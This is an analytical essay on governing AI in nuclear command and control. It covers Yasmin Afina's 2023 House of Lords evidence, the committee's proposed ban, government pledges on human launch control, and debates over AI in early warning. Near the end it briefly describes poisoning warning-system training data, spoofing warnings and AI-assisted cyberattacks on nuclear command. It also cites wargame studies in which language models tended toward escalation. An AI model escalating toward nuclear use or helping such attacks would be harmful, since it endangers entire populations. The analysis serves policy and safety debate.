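Afina said that, the day before the hearing, Elon Musk and others had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. She thought six months was far too short, since ethicists, lawyers and others had worked on the same problems for years without solving them. But she saw value in what she called "slow AI", which would give developers time to test systems thoroughly and build in legal and ethical standards, and let people outside the industry influence the result. It would also be a chance to reconsider how much power lies with the few companies that can afford advanced research.

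The chair, Lord Lisvane, called this "pie in the sky", because slowing down was against the interests of the people investing in AI. Afina conceded that it might not suit them commercially, but said they also had reputations to protect and could face criminal liability if they skipped proper checks. Lisvane doubted that these pressures would affect their profits enough. Afina answered that regulation could add the missing pressure.

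Lisvane's objection is weaker in nuclear command, because the customer is a government that can refuse to buy a system until it passes every test. Vincent Boulanin, the third witness, described the military as already a slow sector, with legal reviews before it adopts new weapons. Afina's reply is also weaker in nuclear command, because secrecy would make it hard to hold a company liable for faulty warning software, and liability would mean little after a nuclear war. But governments compete as well, which is the harder problem. Asked about an arms race, Afina did not think it inevitable, but she doubted that states would restrain themselves.

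She suggested gradual release as a more practical way to slow down. Chatham House was studying how the US Food and Drug Administration handles new products. Applied to AI, this approach would mean introducing systems in stages, auditing them constantly and withdrawing them if problems appeared. Three months later, Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, made the same proposal for commercial AI. They rejected an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency because inspectors can detect traces of uranium and plutonium, but software leaves no such traces. Although they compared AI with nuclear weapons as separate dangers and did not discuss AI inside nuclear command, they warned that relying too heavily on AI in critical national infrastructure could be a serious weakness.

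A government could apply staged release to nuclear warning by running a new program beside the old one for years without acting on its output. This would quickly expose a program that gave ten false alarms a year, but it could not show that false alarms were as rare as they need to be. Ten years without a false alarm would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that they happen less often than about once every three years. The trial would also reveal almost nothing about whether the program could recognise an attack.

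### Human control and what appears on the screen

In her answers, Afina did not set out a rule for AI in nuclear command, and apart from her remark about speed, she mentioned nuclear weapons only in passing. She recalled that the investigative group Bellingcat had found details of American nuclear weapons in Europe in a public flashcard app, where staff at the bases had entered them to help memorise them. She warned that a chatbot connected to the app's database could give this information to anyone who asked. She also cited the test-ban treaty as a sign of how hard it would be to negotiate a new treaty on AI.

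Afina's comments on human control concerned weapons in general. She considered human control more desirable, or even necessary, where many civilians were at risk. In other situations, she said, events might move so fast that human limitations would make it harder to obey the law. That may be true of a ship defending itself against incoming missiles. Afina did not extend the argument to nuclear launch, where it would be dangerous because a mistake is irreversible, even though time is also short.

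She wanted designers to ask at the outset whether a task was worth delegating to AI. If it was, the screen should be easy to use for people who had no part in building the software. One company had told her about a pop-up that froze its targeting program until an operator confirmed that the target was lawful, but an operator who trusts the program may click without checking. Boulanin, not Afina, told the committee that automation bias could make human supervision inadequate. He also expected responsible states to train users before putting a system into service. Afina spoke of users' technical literacy but put more weight on testing, design and constant auditing, and preferred that companies not assess their own systems.

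Afina also compared military software to a navigation app that lets users adjust a suggested route. She argued that suitable settings could let commanders filter out data they did not need at first. That filter would need strict limits in nuclear warning. Petrov's decision depended partly on knowing that radar had not confirmed the attack, and a screen that showed only the program's combined result could have hidden this from him.

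## From late 2023 to 2026: human launch decisions and disputes over other uses of AI

The Lords committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023, eight months after Afina gave evidence. Most of the report dealt with autonomous weapons, but it also recommended that the British government lead international efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications altogether, which went further than anything Afina had proposed.

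### The Lords committee's proposed ban

The committee accepted that AI could make nuclear command more effective. Its summary, UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), explains why it still wanted a ban. AI could set off arms races, and in a crisis it could make a state more likely to use nuclear weapons, deliberately or by accident. Faster decisions could lead to misunderstanding. An attacker could hack the software or tamper with its training data, and users could mistake statistical correlations for facts. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that the committee also worried that AI could threaten the forces a state would need to retaliate after an attack. A state that expected to lose those forces might strike first.

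Afina had raised some of these points, including poor training data, but the summary does not attribute the recommendation to any witness. Its passage on speed is closest to the evidence of Charles Ovink, who told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that compressed decisions could lead to "increased tensions, miscommunication and misunderstanding". The summary uses almost the same words. Afina had endorsed Ovink's answer.

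The Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee also held a hearing on nuclear weapons in June 2023, in which Afina did not take part. James Johnson, of the University of Aberdeen, suggested rules much narrower than a general ban. They would require human supervision and backup systems, settle who is responsible for errors, and perhaps forbid autonomous nuclear launch and cyberattacks on nuclear command. Christopher King, of the UN disarmament office, said that even where people keep control over nuclear use, they need accurate information and as much time as possible.

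A complete ban would have drawbacks. Opening the House of Lords (2024) debate on the report that April, the committee's chair, Lord Lisvane, said that machine learning could improve early warning, help analysts compare intelligence and protect nuclear command from cyberattack. The committee proposed the ban partly because of the danger of hacking, but the ban would rule out a possible defence against it. The ban would also need to define AI. Missile-warning systems already use rule-based programs that many engineers call AI, and a ban that covered them would take working software out of service.

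Lisvane had sounded less absolute when the report came out. He told Army Technology that AI-enabled intelligence gathering might inform political and military decisions, but objected to "consigning decisions to artificial intelligence". This differs from banning AI throughout the system, unless he considered intelligence gathering to be outside it.

Ministers replied in February 2024. They refused some other requests outright, such as one for an official definition of autonomous weapons, but gave no direct answer on the nuclear ban. In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (UK Government, 2024), they promised human political control of British nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". Ministers could keep that promise while using AI in every part of the system except the prime minister's decision. Lisvane complained in the debate that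 they had not committed to removing AI entirely. The defence minister, the Earl of Minto, treated this as a worry about autonomous nuclear weapons and repeated the promise of political control.

A year later, in reply to a parliamentary question about AI in nuclear command, the Ministry of Defence said that research into the risks of AI in "sensitive applications" was under way, which suggests that Britain had not ruled out using AI in nuclear command.

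### What governments have promised

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached the best-known understanding on the subject in Lima in November 2024, two months before Biden left office. They affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and stressed that the risks of AI needed careful thought. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes the consensus as nonbinding and takes it to cover both authorising and executing a launch. Even on that reading, it does not limit the use of AI in early warning, in intelligence, or in preparing the options a leader sees.

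Other governments and officials have chosen different words, which Su and colleagues record, as does Hays (2026) in *On the Precipice*, a paper for the Federation of American Scientists.

| Date | Who made the statement | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | France, the UK and the US | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| February 2024 | The UK | Its nuclear weapons, at the political level |
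| September 2024 | States including France, Pakistan, the UK and the US | Nuclear decision-making |
| November 2024 | China and the US | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Fiscal year 2025 | The US Congress | The execution of a president's decision |
| March 2025 | US Strategic Command | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions |

The word "informing" matters a lot, because an early-warning program plainly informs a president. But France, the UK and the US promised to keep people involved in those actions, which still lets them use AI. According to Su and colleagues, governments have not yet specified which actions count as critical. An officer clicking to confirm a program's warning might be enough to meet that promise.

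Congress stated in the defence act for 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, and it named three concerns: how the weapons function, how forces validate a message from their commanders, and the requirement for positive human action to execute a president's decision. These safeguards do much more to protect the order going out to the forces than the information coming in. In January 2026 Hays still cited this act and the March 2025 statement by General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, as evidence of American policy.

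When Su and colleagues published in October 2025, the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had made no joint formal declaration, although they broadly accepted the principle that humans should make launch decisions. Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons. In December 2024, the commander of Russia's missile forces had said that replacing humans in decisions to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because his forces had not fully studied the technology. He was assessing the software he had then, so he could revise that view.

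The United States dropped a sentence on human control of nuclear use from its 2023 declaration on military AI when it sought wider support. Officials from some states without nuclear weapons were among those who resisted the sentence, because they feared it would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate.

A binding agreement would be difficult to check, and without inspection a government would have to rely on what its rivals said about their software. Johnson told the Lords committee that inspectors can monitor nuclear material because it is physical, whereas AI is mostly software that keeps changing. Afina and Patricia Lewis made a similar argument about commercial AI a few weeks later. King thought an agreement among all the nuclear-armed states would still build confidence, particularly if they also promised not to interfere with each other's command systems.

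A national law would avoid that problem. In April 2023 members of Congress introduced a bill to bar federal money for launching nuclear weapons with an autonomous system. Johnson reported that the bill's opponents thought it would weaken deterrence and give the president less time to respond. The objection about time is weak, since a ban on autonomous launch would not stop a president from using software to assess a warning.

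### The dispute over warning and advice

Few people now defend letting software launch nuclear weapons, so the debate is mostly about what software should be allowed to do before a leader decides whether to launch. Afina now works on military AI generally at UNIDIR, and her specific claims about nuclear command date from 2020 to 2023. Later writers have supported some of those claims and complicated others.

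In January 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held a debate on whether the United States should rely more on AI in nuclear decision-making. The transcript, *PONI Live Debate* (2025), shows that informed people disagree widely. Sarah Mineiro, who runs the company Tanagra Enterprises, argued that AI suits almost all of NC3 except the automated release of nuclear weapons without human supervision, though she admitted to exaggerating a little for the sake of debate. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, called AI far too unreliable for work that allows no failures.

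Part of Mineiro's argument was that, if a missile takes 25 to 30 minutes to arrive, software that quickly identifies it and works out its path gives the president longer to think about the consequences. This explains how speed could be AI's main advantage, "especially in the nuclear realm", as Afina said in 2023. But Cotton stated that Strategic Command will use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", which means speeding up the decision itself rather than leaving more time for it. Air Force and Space Force officers had also talked about shorter decision cycles, according to TWZ's *This Is How the Military Wants AI to Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*. They wanted people in the loop, where a person has to act before anything happens, or at least on the loop, where a person supervises and can step in.

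Her argument also depends on how far apart the adversaries are. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike targeted an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues see this as a strong incentive for Pakistan to use more AI. No leader can deliberate in 45 seconds, even if software produces an assessment instantly. Anyone who responded in that time would be acting on the software's assessment, and radar tracking alone cannot show what kind of warhead a missile carries.

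Scharre came closest to Afina's 2020 comment on the simulated dogfight, applying her argument about training to nuclear war. He argued that because nobody has training data for a nuclear war, the software would be operating outside what it was trained on just when leaders needed it most. Unlike Afina, he also argued that years of good performance in peacetime would teach officers to trust the software, which would make a failure in a crisis harder to catch. Models have improved a great deal since January 2025 and can now handle some new situations, but engineers still have no record of real nuclear attacks to test them on.

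He also repeated the 2020 worry about poisoned data. To show that the military makes serious mistakes without AI, he recalled that in 2007 the US Air Force left six nuclear missiles unattended for 36 hours, during which a crew flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. The example supports caution about the people who would install and maintain the software, but it isn't evidence about AI.

Some of the disagreement came from the meaning of "AI". Mineiro used a definition from American law that covers any machine-based system making predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. By that definition, she was right that AI is already used throughout the system, from chip design to satellite image processing. Scharre accepted chip design as a sensible use but objected to AI in decision-making. A long record of safe use in image processing is a reason to keep using software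 there, but it is little evidence that a program can safely tell a president what an enemy intends.

The Arms Control Association warns that AI in the wider system could give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. Afina and colleagues used the same phrase in 2020 to describe officials who trusted their systems too much, but they were mainly concerned with cyber weaknesses, where the remedy is to look harder for flaws. AI can create false confidence even when nobody has tampered with it, because a program may present a guess in the same way as a measurement.

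Hays is more favourable to AI than Scharre and wants the United States to build it into nuclear command in ways that strengthen resilience and preserve human control. But his account of the modernisation programme supports Afina's 2023 warning about connecting AI to existing command systems. Many components began as analogue technology and are only now becoming digital, and too many organisations still share responsibility for the work, even though the head of Strategic Command is formally in charge. If a new program misread data from an old radar link, engineers in several organisations might each find that their own part worked. Afina had also worried that users would lack technical knowledge. Cotton's request for data scientists who understand AI suggests a shortage of specialists even before the systems reach users.

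Afina also told the Lords that AI could improve the modelling of conflicts for wargames, training and planning, and Mineiro made much the same case. But in SIPRI's study, Su and colleagues cite several studies and wargames in which large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, showed the potential to contribute to escalation or nuclear use. They add that the lack of data on nuclear crises compels developers to rely on such models. That goes too far, because a government can also leave the task to people. Still, planners who used a language model to play the enemy could come to expect the real enemy to behave as the model did, a risk that modelling a weapon's physical effects does not carry.

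Su and colleagues expect no general ban on AI, because states hope to gain an advantage from it. They propose that nuclear-armed states identify which features of AI they find destabilising, work out how each might cause problems in a particular part of nuclear command, and agree on standards for testing and review. Afina had asked designers to decide at the outset whether a task was worth giving to AI. The SIPRI proposal applies her question to one function at a time, which makes it easier to answer than asking it about NC3 as a whole.

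They also suggest that governments could sooner agree an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems and adapt crisis hotlines to incidents involving AI. The ban would extend to vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional arms, so that no state could evade it by relabelling its systems. In a case like the Norwegian rocket of 1995, when another capital had the missing information, a hotline would have been more useful than any ban. But neither step would make a warning program more accurate, and Afina's concerns about data and testing would remain.

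### Attacking nuclear command with AI

The 2020 paper recorded the view that few states had the expertise, money and time to carry out a serious cyberattack on nuclear command. AI has since become much better at some of the work such an attack requires.

Su and colleagues call AI a force multiplier for cyber operations that target nuclear command before a launch. They also cite talks between Chinese and American experts, who worried that a third party might carry out such an operation to provoke a conflict. If attacks take fewer resources with AI, more groups could attempt them.

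AI can help an attacker turn a software flaw into a working attack. An attacker who already knew which software a command post ran could now do this with fewer experts, and could rewrite the code with less effort whenever the operators changed something. But a model cannot work out the layout of a secret network from public information alone, so the attacker would still have to spy, steal documents or recruit an insider. Testing would also remain difficult, because the attacker would need a close copy of the target to know whether the malware worked.

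Someone who can attack ordinary software may not be able to penetrate NC3. Some of the older equipment is probably a poor target for a model that learned from modern code, but that protection is shrinking. Hays warns that the move from analogue to digital systems creates new cyber weaknesses, and ordinary hacking skill will be more useful against the new systems the more they resemble ordinary software.

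Suppliers are easier to reach. If a contractor with weak passwords held training data for a warning program, AI could make it easier to break in and alter that data.

King told the Lords committee in 2023 that someone could use AI to spoof a warning system, or even to deepfake signs of a nuclear strike, and that sophisticated non-state groups might try. The 2020 cost estimate does not cover such deception, because it is based on an attacker having to break in, which deception might not require.

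Defenders can use the same tools, as Afina and colleagues predicted in writing about automated repair. But a flaw remains until someone installs the fix, and armed forces have sometimes been slow to do that, as the French navy was before the Conficker virus spread. If AI shortens the time from discovering a flaw to exploiting it, such delays become more dangerous. The 2020 premise still looks sound for the most secret and isolated parts of nuclear command, but less so for the suppliers and data archives they depend on.
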